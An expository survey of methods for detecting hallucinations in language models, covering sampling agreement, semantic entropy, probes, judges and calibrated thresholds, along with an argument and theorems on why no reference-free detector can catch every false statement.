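Across the models in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above the confidence computed from token probabilities for the same answers. A detector can still work when a model is overconfident, as long as wrong answers get lower numbers than right ones, because the cut-off can be set at 95% instead of 60%. But according to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters mostly report near-maximum confidence whether they are right or wrong, in which case no cut-off can separate right answers from wrong ones.

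### Agreement among samples

A detector can ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree, instead of asking the model how confident it is. Manakul and colleagues built SelfCheckGPT on this idea. They assumed that facts a model has learned will recur across samples, while invented details will vary. SelfCheckGPT needs only the model's text output, so it works with commercial models.

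SelfCheckGPT checks a response by drawing 20 more at a higher temperature, which makes them more varied. It then compares each sentence of the original response with each new response. In the most accurate of its five variants, another language model reads a new response and decides whether it supports the sentence. The sentence's score is the share of new responses that don't support it, so if 14 of the 20 don't, the score is 0.7.

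A variant that takes less compute uses a small model trained to recognize contradictions. The variant that takes the least counts the words in the samples and gives a sentence a high score if it contains a word that is rare in them. This worked surprisingly well.

Manakul and colleagues tested these variants on 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, that GPT-3 had written. Human annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. The researchers measured how well each method detected these sentences by the area under its precision-recall curve. Random guessing scored 0.73, matching the share of sentences with errors. The measures based on GPT-3's token probabilities scored 0.81 to 0.88, and the best variant of SelfCheckGPT scored 0.93.

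In a harder test, the methods had to find only the serious errors in passages that GPT-3 had not invented entirely. Guessing scored 0.30, the best token-probability measure 0.39 and SelfCheckGPT 0.53. SelfCheckGPT's score rose to 0.65 when the same procedure compared each sentence with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article instead of the 20 samples.

Each passage has about eight sentences, so the best variant needs about 160 calls to the model that does the comparing, in addition to generating the 20 new responses. Manakul and colleagues acknowledge that this much computation may be impractical and suggest the contradiction model as a compromise.

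### Semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues also compare repeated answers, but they treat the answers as a probability distribution over meanings and measure its spread. The detector draws ten answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one meaning. A language model decides whether one answer implies another. If C₁, C₂ and so on are the groups, then

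P(C | x) = sum of P(s | x) over the answers s in group C

SE(x) = −Σ P(C | x) ln P(C | x)

The second sum runs over all groups, with the group probabilities divided by their total so that they add up to 1. The formula needs token probabilities, but a discrete version replaces P(C | x) with the fraction of sampled answers in group C. The discrete version needs only text and performs about equally well.

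Suppose that, of ten answers to a question about a birthday, five give 3 July, three give 15 June and two give 1 January. The discrete version gives

SE = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322 ≈ 1.03 nats

where the nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. Ten answers with ten different dates would give ln 10, or about 2.30 nats. Ten identical answers form one group with probability 1, so the semantic entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0.

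Semantic entropy is 0 when all the repeated answers have the same meaning, whether they are right or wrong. Ten replies correctly stating that fado is the national music of Portugal get the same score as ten wrongly stating that Adam Kalai was born on 3 July. The formula doesn't refer to the true answer, so the value of 1.03 doesn't depend on which of the three dates is correct, or on whether any of them is. Semantic entropy measures how much the model's answers to a question vary in meaning, and every answer to that question gets the same score.

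The grouping step can also go wrong. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and some answers gave 1 October 1998 while others gave only 1998. The detector treated these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer. Whether they differ depends on how precise an answer the user wants, which the formula does not take into account.

The method requires generating ten answers and comparing each new answer, in both directions, with one member of each existing group. The comparisons take 18 checks if all ten answers agree and up to 90 if they all differ.

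### Splitting long texts into claims

A paragraph may make a dozen claims, and a reader couldn't tell from a single score which one to distrust. SelfCheckGPT scores each sentence separately and averages the results to score the passage. Manakul and colleagues point out that even one sentence can contain both true and false information.

Farquhar and colleagues tested individual claims. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other biographical material online, and a program extracted 150 claims from the biographies. Regenerating each sentence would have been an unfair test, because one version might describe the person's family and the next her career. Such differences reflect uncertainty about what to write next rather than about the facts.

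The detector turns each claim back into questions. For a claim such as "She was born in Leeds", a language model might write "Where was she born?" GPT-4 then answers each question three more times, without seeing the biography that contains the claim. The detector computes the semantic entropy of the three answers together with the original claim, and averages this over the questions for that claim. If three of the four agree and one differs, the entropy is 0.56 nats, and if all four differ, it is 1.39 nats.

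This method ranked false claims above true ones better than a version of P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. The amount of computation grows with the length of the text. Forty claims with two questions each require 240 more answers, in addition to extracting the claims and writing the questions.

### Probes and judges

A probe looks at the network's internal activations instead of its output. As a model processes a question and answer, each layer represents each token as a long list of numbers, h. The simplest probe multiplies these numbers by weights w, adds a constant b, and converts the result to a probability:

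P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

To fit w and b, researchers need full access to the model and a set of answers already labelled right or wrong. They assume that whatever separates right from wrong answers in this set will also do so for new questions.

In an earlier method related to these probes, Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. They sampled 30 of the model's answers to each trivia question, added an extra output to the model, and trained it to predict from the question alone how many answers would be right. On new trivia questions, it reached an AUROC of 0.86.

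Once trained, a probe takes very little compute to run. Yao, Feng and Xia (2026) report in *When Answers Stray from Questions* that theirs uses under 2% of the compute needed to generate the answer. However, probes can do much worse on subjects missing from their training data.

A second language model can judge an answer in one call, using only the text of the question and answer, though it may be larger and more expensive than the model that wrote the answer. This assumes that the judge is more accurate on the subject or makes different mistakes. SelfCheckGPT also uses a second model, but only to check whether one text supports another, which can be done without establishing whether either is true.

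### From a score to a decision

Turning any of these scores into a decision requires a threshold. If one of ten sampled answers differs in meaning from the rest, the semantic entropy is 0.33 nats. If two differ from the rest but agree with each other, it is 0.50. A threshold of 0.4 therefore flags the second case but not the first. A threshold of 0.2 flags any disagreement, but ten identical answers still pass, even if they are wrong.

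Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, set the threshold by choosing an acceptable false alarm rate, the share of questions flagged among those that the model answers correctly. They first collect a calibration set C of questions that the model answers correctly and compute the score for each. For a new question with score t, they calculate

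q = (1 + number of questions in C with a score of at least t) / (1 + number of questions in C)

Suppose the calibration set has 99 questions, and only four score as high as the new one. Then q is 5/100, or 5%. If the acceptable false alarm rate is 10%, the detector flags the new question, since a correctly answered question would seldom score so high. The full procedure also includes a small safety margin. To use several scores, the detector computes q for each and applies tighter thresholds so that the extra tests don't add false alarms.

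The guarantee covers only false alarms, and it holds only if new questions resemble those in the calibration set. How many wrong answers the detector catches, which Li and colleagues call its detection power, depends on how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. The method needs no reference answers for new questions, but building the calibration set requires them.

Another way is to reject a chosen share of questions and measure accuracy on the rest. In the GPT-4 biographies, semantic entropy gave the best accuracy until the detector had rejected about 20% of the claims, after which P(True) was slightly more accurate. The method with the higher AUROC is therefore not always better at a particular threshold.

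### What the detectors achieve

Farquhar and colleagues' evaluation is still the usual benchmark. They tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on trivia, general knowledge, biomedical questions, search queries and arithmetic problems. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, and the average for each of the three model families was between 0.78 and 0.81.

Semantic entropy is meant to detect only arbitrary errors that vary between samples, but the test counted every wrong answer, including errors that the model repeats. The paper therefore treats 0.79 as a lower bound on how well the method detects the errors it is meant for.

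Later evaluations mostly agree that comparing meanings works better than using token probabilities. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-Based Uncertainty* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested three open models from 2023 on four question sets. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) covers trivia and two medical sets. Yao and colleagues tested four open models, two from the newer Qwen3 family. The table lists their AUROC values, with averages in the first two rows and ranges of individual results in the others.

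| Evaluation | Token probabilities | P(True) | Agreement in meaning | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farquhar and colleagues, average of 30 tests | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Wang and colleagues, averages for three models | 0.62–0.66 | 0.68–0.73 | 0.75–0.77 | not tested |
| *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* | 0.50–0.78 | not listed | 0.65–0.88 | not listed |
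| Yao and colleagues, 16 tests | 0.52–0.76 | 0.58–0.81 | 0.66–0.81 | 0.74–0.87 |

Yao and colleagues used the probe in the last row, an existing one, for comparison. Their own probe reached 0.78 to 0.92 when they trained and tested it on the same kinds of questions. They measured agreement with a method related to semantic entropy that groups answers by numerical similarity.

Their results also suggest that the advantage of sampling over P(True) may be shrinking. Averaged over the four sets of questions, P(True) rises from 0.68 for the smallest model (2 billion parameters) to 0.78 for the largest (30 billion), while agreement stays between 0.74 and 0.77 for all four models. Farquhar and colleagues had noticed that P(True) improved with model size and might catch up. But the four models also differ in age and training, so size may not be the cause.

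Performance depends heavily on the questions. In *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.70 in one test and 0.46 in another, no better than guessing. *BEACON* (Bera, Ali and colleagues, 2026) pooled questions from seven benchmarks, all answered by one 7-billion-parameter model. Semantic entropy reached only 0.60 and a simplified version of SelfCheckGPT 0.58. A classifier trained on labelled examples to combine 31 signals reached 0.81, but needed 28 to 30 model calls per question.

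The gain from combining signals may be smaller than it looks. When Bera and colleagues trained and tested the classifier within one benchmark at a time, its AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.75, always below the 0.81 it reached on the pooled data. Having fewer training examples may explain part of the drop, but the pooled classifier could also have gained by recognizing which benchmark a question came from, because the error rate ranged from 27% on one benchmark to 85% on another. The labels were also crude, since an answer counted as correct if its numerical similarity to a reference answer exceeded 0.85. One of the weakest results, 0.56, was on a benchmark that includes questions with no answer, where they found that the model kept inventing answers without any sign of uncertainty.

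## The argument that no such score can catch every false statement

Better scores or more samples might raise these figures, but a short argument shows that no reference-free detector is guaranteed to catch every false statement while passing the true ones.

Suppose a model's training data ended in March, when Ana Ruiz was mayor of a certain town. In September someone asks the model who the mayor is, and it answers "Ana Ruiz". Consider two situations, one in which she is still in office and another in which she resigned in June and her deputy took over. Nobody has changed the model since March, so in both situations it assigns the same probabilities, has the same internal activations and would give the same range of answers if someone asked again, although its answer is true in the first and false in the second.

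The general argument is:

1. A reference-free detector computes its score from the model, the prompt and the output, using a rule that doesn't vary with the facts.
2. Two situations can have the same model, prompt and output, even though the output is true in one and false in the other.
3. The detector therefore gives the output the same score in both situations.
4. Any threshold either passes the output in both situations, and so misses a falsehood, or flags it in both, and so rejects a truth.

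"The model" here includes its internal states and any further samples drawn from it, so the argument covers token probabilities, stated confidence, semantic entropy and probes. A detector that relies on random samples may flag the answer on one run and pass it on the next, but the probability of a flag, q, is the same in both situations. The detector is wrong with probability q if Ruiz is still mayor, and 1 − q if she has left. These two probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is one half or more.

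Das and Srivastava make a similar point about training data. Many different sources could have produced the same collection of documents, so nobody can tell from the documents alone how much a model hallucinates. Kalai and Vempala handle this by assigning a probability to each possible source.

### What follows and what does not

The argument can't be used to estimate how many errors a detector must miss. Suppose a model names the March mayors of 10,000 towns, and 200 of those towns have a new mayor by September. If the detector gives every answer the same score, it can accept them all and miss 200 errors, or flag them all and reject 9,800 correct answers. The argument would be equally valid if one town had changed its mayor, or 5,000.

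A correct rule can still exist. If Ruiz has resigned, a rule that flags "Ana Ruiz" is right about this question, and a long enough list of such rules would be right about every question. But someone would have to find out about the resignation to write the rule, and the list would be a reference stored inside the detector. So the argument limits what people can build without outside information.

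A model can sometimes avoid the problem by making a weaker claim. "As of March, the mayor was Ana Ruiz" is true in both situations, so there is no error to detect. But a user who needs to write to the current mayor still can't rely on the name.

### Why scores can still beat chance

The argument holds as long as both situations are possible, even if they are not equally likely. If thousands of writers in the training data call Canberra the capital of Australia, the statement is false only if they all made the same mistake or Australia has since moved its capital. Both are possible, but a detector that ignores them will rarely be wrong. The argument is therefore consistent with the average AUROC of 0.79 that Farquhar and colleagues report.

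A high score mostly reflects what the training text contained. Gumaan (2025), in *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models*, notes that a model may give a guess high probability because of patterns it has learned rather than because the guess is correct. Hundreds of news reports from before March may make "Ana Ruiz" a very probable answer, but they contain no information about June. How much to trust the score depends on how often mayors change, which is a fact about the world.

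### Claims that the text itself settles

The argument doesn't apply to claims that are true in every possible situation or false in every one. The product of 17 and 24 is always 408, so an answer of 398 is wrong, and a detector can find the error by redoing the multiplication. The same is true of contradictions. If a biography says a woman was born in 1950 and turned 30 in 1970, at least one of the statements is false. A detector can establish this without a reference, although it can't determine which statement to correct.

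The definition of hallucination matters here too. If it means a departure from a source that the user supplied, the prompt and the output together determine whether the answer is a hallucination. In Gumaan's example, a source places the Eiffel Tower in Paris and a summary places it in Rome. The summary contradicts the source wherever the tower really is, so the argument doesn't apply. A program that compares the two texts can still make mistakes, but better programs could in principle remove them. (The supplied document is itself a reference, so this kind of check isn't strictly reference-free.)

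### Detectors trained on labels

The premise that the detector's rule doesn't vary with the facts fails if researchers trained the detector on labelled answers. Suppose someone checks the answer "Ana Ruiz" in September and adds it to the training set. The label will be "correct" in one situation and "wrong" in the other, so training can produce a different detector in each. The detector then depends on outside information about who the mayor is, which it got through the labels.

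Labels on other questions can help only indirectly. A detector might learn from labeled answers about other towns that models are often out of date about mayors, or that certain activations tend to accompany wrong answers, and this can make it more accurate on average. But if all the labels would be the same whether or not Ruiz resigned, the trained detector would be the same too, and it would give her name the same score either way.

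### When agreement is evidence

In section 265 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein considers someone who is unsure when a train leaves and checks the time by picturing a page of the timetable. He objects that the mental picture can't confirm the memory if nobody can test whether the picture is correct. He compares this to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it says is true. The remark is part of his argument against the possibility of a private language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* warns that every reading of that argument is controversial, but the point about newspapers holds on any reading.

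Agreement can nevertheless be strong evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* traces the modern debate to the philosopher C. I. Lewis, who wrote in 1946 about unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Each report may be weak evidence alone, but a false witness could tell any of many stories, so two false witnesses are unlikely to tell the same one.

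Suppose two acquaintances each say that a colleague's birthday is 9 May. Each is right about birthdays half the time and, when wrong, is equally likely to name any of the other 364 dates. Let h be the probability that one of them says "9 May" if that is the true date, and f the probability of saying it if the date is wrong. If their reports are independent, then

odds after n agreeing reports = prior odds × (h/f)ⁿ

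Here h is 1/2 and f is 1/2 × 1/364, so h/f is 364. Before any reports, the odds in favour of 9 May are 1 to 364. The first report makes the odds even, a probability of 50%. The second raises them to 364 to 1, a probability of 99.7%.

The multiplication requires conditional independence. Writing A for the claim and E₁ and E₂ for the two reports, the condition is

P(E₂ | E₁, A) = P(E₂ | A) and P(E₂ | E₁, not A) = P(E₂ | not A)

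The condition means that once we know whether the claim is true, hearing one report does not help us predict whether the other witness will make the same claim. It fails if the second acquaintance merely repeats what the first one said. The second report would then be "9 May" whether or not that was true, so the probability stays at 50%. A second copy of the newspaper would not change the probability either.

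Random samples from a language model are drawn independently, but they all come from the same probabilities, which the model learned from its training data, so they aren't independent evidence about the world. If training left nearly all the probability on one wrong date, the next sample will almost certainly give that date again. Agreement among samples is therefore good evidence of what the model will answer next time, but it is evidence of the true date only to the extent that the model's wrong answers tend to vary.

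Philosophers have also asked whether independent reports can support a claim if none of them has any credibility alone. Laurence BonJour argued in 1985 that they can, but Erik Olsson published a general proof in 2002 that they can't. If a single report leaves the probability of the claim unchanged, h equals f, so (h/f)ⁿ is 1 for any number of reports. Michael Huemer, who had earlier argued for the same conclusion, now thinks the proof defines independence and lack of credibility badly, and has shown that agreement could still help under other definitions. A single answer from a language model usually has some credibility, so this dispute matters less for language models than the problem that a model's repeated answers aren't independent.

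Agreement is not a perfect guide to truth, even among independent and credible reports. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved in 2003, and Olsson in 2005, that no informative measure of how well a set of reports fits together always ranks the set more likely to be true higher, other things being equal. Bovens and Hartmann's proof compares two sets of three claims, where the first is more probable than the second if the witnesses are less reliable, but less probable if they are more reliable. Whichever set a measure ranks higher is therefore the less probable one at some level of reliability.

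Semantic entropy isn't a coherence measure in the theorems' technical sense, because it uses the frequency of repeated answers rather than the probabilities of the claims. Like those measures, though, it leaves out how reliable the model is on the subject. The theorems still allow coherence to be a useful sign of truth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, computer simulations by Angere suggest that, for almost all established measures, the more coherent set is usually also the more probable one.

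Disagreement can support a firmer conclusion than agreement. If ten answers give 3 July five times, 15 June three times and 1 January twice, at least five are wrong, because at most one of the dates is right. If all ten give the same date, they could all be right or all be wrong.

### A hundred questions

Suppose a model receives 100 questions. It answers 70 correctly every time. It guesses on another 20, choosing each time among four equally likely wrong answers. It gives the same wrong answer every time to each of the last 10. A detector samples several answers to each question and accepts the answer only if all the samples agree.

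| Samples per question | Guessed questions that pass, on average | All questions that pass, on average | Share of those with a false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 100 | 30% |
| 2 | 5 | 85 | 17.6% |
| 3 | 1.25 | 81.25 | 13.8% |
| 5 | 0.08 | 80.08 | 12.6% |
| 10 | almost 0 | 80 | 12.5% |

The second sample removes most of the guesses because two guesses agree only a quarter of the time. With ten samples, the check catches practically all of the guesses, which make up 20 of the 30 errors. It passes 80 answers, of which 10 (12.5%) are false. More samples can't reduce that share, because the model repeats those 10 errors as consistently as it repeats the 70 correct answers.

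A stricter threshold doesn't help either, because all 80 answers have the same score. If the detector randomly rejects half, it passes about 35 correct answers and 5 false ones, so 12.5% of the answers it passes are still false. To remove every false answer, it would have to reject all 70 correct ones too.

This check has an AUROC of 0.83 because two thirds of the errors always rank as more suspect than a correct answer, and the other third always tie with one, which counts as half. So a detector can score higher than Farquhar and colleagues' average for semantic entropy even if it cannot catch a third of the errors.

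Now suppose that further training replaces all 20 guesses with consistently correct answers but leaves the 10 repeated errors unchanged. The model's accuracy rises from 70% to 90%, and 10% of the answers that pass are now false. Yet the AUROC falls to 0.5, because the detector can't find any of the remaining errors. A detector's AUROC can therefore fall because the model has improved. These group sizes are invented, and experiments are needed to measure how many errors real models repeat.

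### Learning to detect from true statements alone

If a detector can't identify false statements from the model alone, it might learn to do so from many true statements. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) analyse this approach using E. Mark Gold and Dana Angluin's theory of language learning.

The argument starts from a list of possible worlds, each defined by the set of statements that are true in it. An adversary chooses one of these worlds as the actual one, along with a set of statements that the model can output. The detector then receives true statements one at a time, in any order, and every true statement eventually appears. It can check whether the model can output a particular statement and whether a statement is true in any given world on the list, but it is not told which world the adversary chose.

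After each new statement, the detector guesses whether the model hallucinates, meaning that the model can output at least one falsehood. The detector succeeds "in the limit" if its guesses are all correct after some finite number of steps. It never receives feedback and doesn't have to know when it has reached that point.

Karbasi and colleagues prove that a detector can succeed for a collection of worlds if and only if a learner can identify the actual world in the limit from the true statements the detector receives. Identification is enough for detection because a detector that has identified the world can go through the statements in order, looking for one that the model outputs and that is false in that world.

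For the other direction, a learner can run the detector on each possible world, treating the statements that are true in that world as a model's output. The detector eventually flags every world whose statements include one that is actually false. The learner also discards any world that lacks a true statement it has already seen. If several worlds have the same true statements, it keeps only the first on the list. Eventually the first remaining world is the actual one.

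Angluin's earlier work shows that learners can identify the true world in relatively few collections of possible worlds. A small example shows how identification can fail. Suppose the statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and either all of them are true or only the first n are, for some number n. The model can output every statement, so it hallucinates unless all of them are true.

The adversary first repeats statement 1. If that is the only true statement, the detector must eventually report hallucination. The adversary then adds statement 2 and repeats both until the detector reports hallucination again, then adds statement 3, and so on. Every statement eventually appears, so the full sequence is consistent with a world where all of them are true and the model never hallucinates. The detector can't establish this from any finite set of true statements, and it has failed because it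 reported hallucination infinitely many times.

(Karbasi and colleagues use a different example, in which the multiples of i are the true statements in world i, and claim that no detector can succeed there. This is a mistake. In world 2, the number 2 eventually appears, and from then on the smallest number seen so far identifies the world. Their theorem doesn't depend on the example.)

The result changes if the detector also receives labelled errors. In this version, every possible statement eventually appears with a label saying whether it is true. Karbasi and colleagues prove that a detector can then succeed for every countable collection of worlds, meaning any collection that can be put in a numbered list. The detector reports hallucination if the model can output any statement labelled false so far. This works because any falsehood the model can output eventually appears with its label.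 In the example above, if only the first n statements are true, the detector can identify this when statement n + 1 arrives labelled false.

Karbasi and colleagues see this as theoretical support for training models on human feedback. The support is limited because their detector catches a falsehood only after someone has labelled that very statement, which makes it in effect a growing reference list. A probe trained on a few thousand labelled answers has to judge statements that nobody has labelled, and the theorem does not show that it can. They leave open, among other questions, how many labelled errors a reliable detector needs and how wrong labels would affect it.

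Karbasi and colleagues argue that the impossibility result should apply to real detectors because their setting favors the detector. The training statements contain no errors, the model receives no prompts, and the detector has unlimited time and computing power. If detection is impossible even under these conditions, they expect it to be harder in practice.

In other ways the setting is harder than practice. The adversary can choose the model's outputs without regard to the truth, whereas a real model learned from text that is often true. The detector also has no access to the model's probabilities. And it has to judge everything the model could output, so it must find even a single falsehood among infinitely many statements. Karbasi and colleagues suggest an easier task for future work, in which the detector only has to report whether the density of falsehoods exceeds a threshold.

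A detector can judge a single fixed statement correctly in the limit by calling it false until it appears among the true ones, and true from then on. This doesn't help someone who needs a judgment now, since a true statement may not appear for a very long time. But it means that the theorem doesn't rule out a detector that judges individual answers, as semantic entropy and most other methods try to do. The case of the mayor is a more direct objection to such detectors.

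### A reference-free metric is itself a model

Researchers also use reference-free scores to compare systems that translate or summarize text. As Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025), in *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, explain, human-written reference texts are expensive, and for tasks such as dialogue it isn't simple to create them at all. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, argue that such a metric is really another generation model. It takes an input x and an output y and produces a number M(x, y), just as a translation model assigns a score to each possible translation. Anyone with enough computing power could therefore use the metric to generate text, by searching for the output with the highest score:

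g(x) = arg max over y of M(x, y)

The same reasoning shows that a perfect hallucination detector is impossible without outside information. Suppose a detector could judge any proposed birthday correctly. Someone could then find a stranger's birthday by testing all 366 dates and keeping the one the detector accepts, so the detector would contain the birthday of every person it could judge. If a birthday is missing from the training data and nothing in the data helps predict it, a detector built only from the model has no source for it.

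Deutsch and colleagues tested the effect of searching for the output with the highest score. One of their metrics, Prism-src, uses the average log-probability that a translation model gives to each token. They used that model to translate a German sentence saying that a man isn't ill but only has "einen mächtigen Kater". *Kater* can mean a tomcat or a hangover, and the human translator correctly wrote that he has quite a hangover. The model wrote that he has "only one powerful cat". Prism-src scored the model's wrong translation at −0.4 and the correct human translation at −1.6, where higher is better.

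The preference also appeared in systems' overall scores. In a set of German-to-English translations, all but one of the competing systems scored higher on Prism-src than the human translations did. Deutsch and colleagues suspect that this is because translation models trained on the same data tend to make similar mistakes, so a metric built from one of them gives the others higher scores for those mistakes. COMET-QE, a metric trained on human judgments of translation quality, gave machine output less of an advantage.

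They also used the output that scored highest on each metric as if it were a human reference, and measured how closely each competing system's output matched it. These similarity scores correlated strongly with the metric's own scores, at 0.95 for Prism-src, 0.92 for COMET-QE and 0.88 for QuestEval, a metric for summaries. Scoring a system without a reference was roughly equivalent to comparing its output with a reference written by the metric's own model. If a system produces something better than that reference, the metric may give it a lower score because it differs.

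This evidence has limits. Deutsch and colleagues mostly judged the quality of the high-scoring outputs with other automatic metrics, because new human ratings would have cost too much. An earlier study by Agrawal and colleagues found no sign that Prism-src ranked systems higher than human judges did because their outputs resembled its own translations. Deutsch and colleagues reply that the bias exists even if it didn't distort those rankings, and acknowledge that some reference-free metrics have matched human judgments better than reference-based ones.

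They advise against using reference-free scores to decide which system is best, because developers would then reward whatever the metric's model gets wrong. But they accept using such scores to flag individual translations that may need editing. A hallucination detector can likewise flag factual claims for checking, as long as nobody treats the claims it passes as verified.

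## Errors that a model repeats with confidence

In the hypothetical example of 100 questions, comparing samples could not expose the 10 that the model got wrong the same way every time. How much this matters in practice depends on how many of a real model's errors are repeated this way and whether other scores can find them.

### Counting repeated errors

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted such errors in nine open Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, using science questions from SciQ and trivia questions from TriviaQA. For each question, they recorded the greedy answer, which the model builds by taking the most probable token at every step. If that answer was wrong, they drew 15 random samples at a temperature of 0.5 and used a language-inference model to compare the meanings. They call an error self-consistent if all 16 answers mean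 the same thing, and inconsistent otherwise.

Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of the larger models' errors, as they did after further training in the invented example.

The total number of repeated errors can stay the same across model sizes even when the questions behind them change. A larger model may learn some answers that a smaller one repeatedly got wrong, but consistently give the same wrong answer to other questions on which the smaller one guessed. Tan and colleagues compare totals rather than following individual questions, so their counts can't separate these two changes.

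The test also counts some varying errors as self-consistent. If a model gives a different answer 10% of the time, there is still about a one in five chance (0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.21) that 15 samples will all agree. A temperature of 0.5 also makes unlikely answers rarer than at the usual setting of 1. Some of the self-consistent errors would probably vary across 100 samples at a higher temperature.

### How the detectors did

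Tan and colleagues then tested detectors on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For each model and question set, they built two test sets of equal size. The wrong answers were all inconsistent errors in one and all self-consistent errors in the other. Llama 3.1 70B graded the answers against the answer key, and a human who checked 300 of the grades disagreed with one.

For Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 on inconsistent errors and 0.46 on self-consistent ones. The table gives the average over all eight combinations of model and question set.

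| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| The same, plus a second model's internal states | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| The same, plus a second model's internal states | 0.94 | 0.86 |

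The result for semantic entropy follows almost entirely from how the researchers chose the errors. They selected wrong answers on which samples agree, then applied a detector that flags disagreement. The AUROC can fall below 0.5 because samples disagree on some right answers. If every wrong answer has an entropy of 0 and a share v of the right answers have a higher entropy, the AUROC is (1 − v)/2. An AUROC of 0.46 would mean that samples disagreed on about 8% of the right answers.

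The other rows are more informative because nobody used P(True) or internal states to select the errors. P(True) lost about half of its advantage over guessing. The probes lost less, but their training data included labelled examples of the same type of error, which a detector in ordinary use might not have.

The rows with a second model come from Tan and colleagues' own method. They noticed that different models tend to repeat different errors. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error, only 9.6% led Llama 3.1 70B to make the same error consistently. They therefore had a second model read the question and the first model's answer, trained another probe on the second model's internal states, and combined the two scores:

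score = (1 − λ) × first model's probe + λ × second model's probe

They chose the weight λ by testing 21 values on held-out questions. Using the second model takes only one extra pass because it doesn't have to generate anything.

Part of the gain seems to come from the second model's greater knowledge. When Qwen2.5 7B wrote the answers and the much larger Qwen2.5 72B read them, the best λ was 1, meaning the first model's own states received no weight. But a smaller second model can also help. For the self-consistent errors on SciQ, a probe on Qwen2.5 7B's own states reached 0.825 and a probe on Llama 3.2 3B, a smaller model from another family, reached 0.813, while combining the two gave 0.845. The two models probably make partly different mistakes. It is disputed whether second models and probes can close the gap more generally.

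### Crossing agreement with token confidence

A model can repeat a wrong answer without giving it a high probability each time, because it may word the same answer in many ways. *DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) therefore treats agreement among samples and token confidence as two separate properties, which gives four kinds of error. The last three columns of the table show which scores should be able to detect each kind.

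| Kind of error | Agreement | Token confidence | Agreement score | Token-probability score | Second model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | low | high | yes | no | yes |
| Entrenched | high | high | no | no | only if its training differs |
| Confabulation | low | low | yes | yes | yes |
| Knotted | high | low | no | yes | yes |

For the first two scores, the table is true by definition. For example, a score that flags low agreement can't flag an answer with high agreement. Experiments are needed to find out how common each kind of error is and whether a judge catches what the other scores miss.

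Chauhan tested Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on about 500 questions from each of four sets. Each answer received 15 scores. Six measured agreement using five samples, five used token probabilities, and four came from judges. Chauhan separated "high" from "low" at the cut-off that maximized the share of wrong answers flagged minus the share of right answers flagged.

The results for judges are mixed. One set, PopQA, asks about people and things whose Wikipedia page views are known. For Llama's false answers to these questions, Chauhan looked at the cases where the best agreement score and the best judge gave different verdicts. In 72% of them the samples agreed, which means that the agreement score had passed the answer and the judge had flagged it. For GPT-4o, however, 70% of such cases were confabulations, where the agreement score had flagged the answer and the judge had missed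 it. Chauhan counts this second result in favour of judges too, but by the definitions in the table it favours the agreement score. (The best judge of GPT-4o's answers on this set happened to be Llama, a much weaker model.)

On TriviaQA, the best score of each type had an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.84 for Llama, but only 0.65 to 0.68 for GPT-4o and 0.63 to 0.67 for Gemini. Chauhan suggests that more of the larger models' errors are entrenched. That explanation would fit Tan and colleagues' counts, but GPT-4o made only 98 errors on TriviaQA and Gemini 84, so their AUROC estimates are imprecise. On PopQA, however, the best AUROC was higher for GPT-4o (0.80) than for Llama (0.77).

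Chauhan also reports how many answers of various types fall into each cell, but these figures include right answers. For example, 87% of Llama's answers about popular subjects had high agreement and high token confidence. This is not a rate of entrenched errors. Many of those answers were presumably right, since a model should be consistent and confident about well-known facts.

### Questions that nobody can answer

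One of Chauhan's four sets consists of 500 questions with no known answer, taken from a collection called SelfAware. A model that gives a definite answer to such a question has made it up. By Chauhan's count, GPT-4o did so on 91% of them, Llama on 93% and Gemini on 88%.

Almost every score failed on this set. For GPT-4o, 13 of the 15 scores had an AUROC below 0.5, and P(True) fell from 0.675 on TriviaQA to 0.331. Combining scores from different families didn't help either, with AUROCs between 0.41 and 0.61 across the three models. Chauhan calls this a universal blind spot of methods that use only a model's output.

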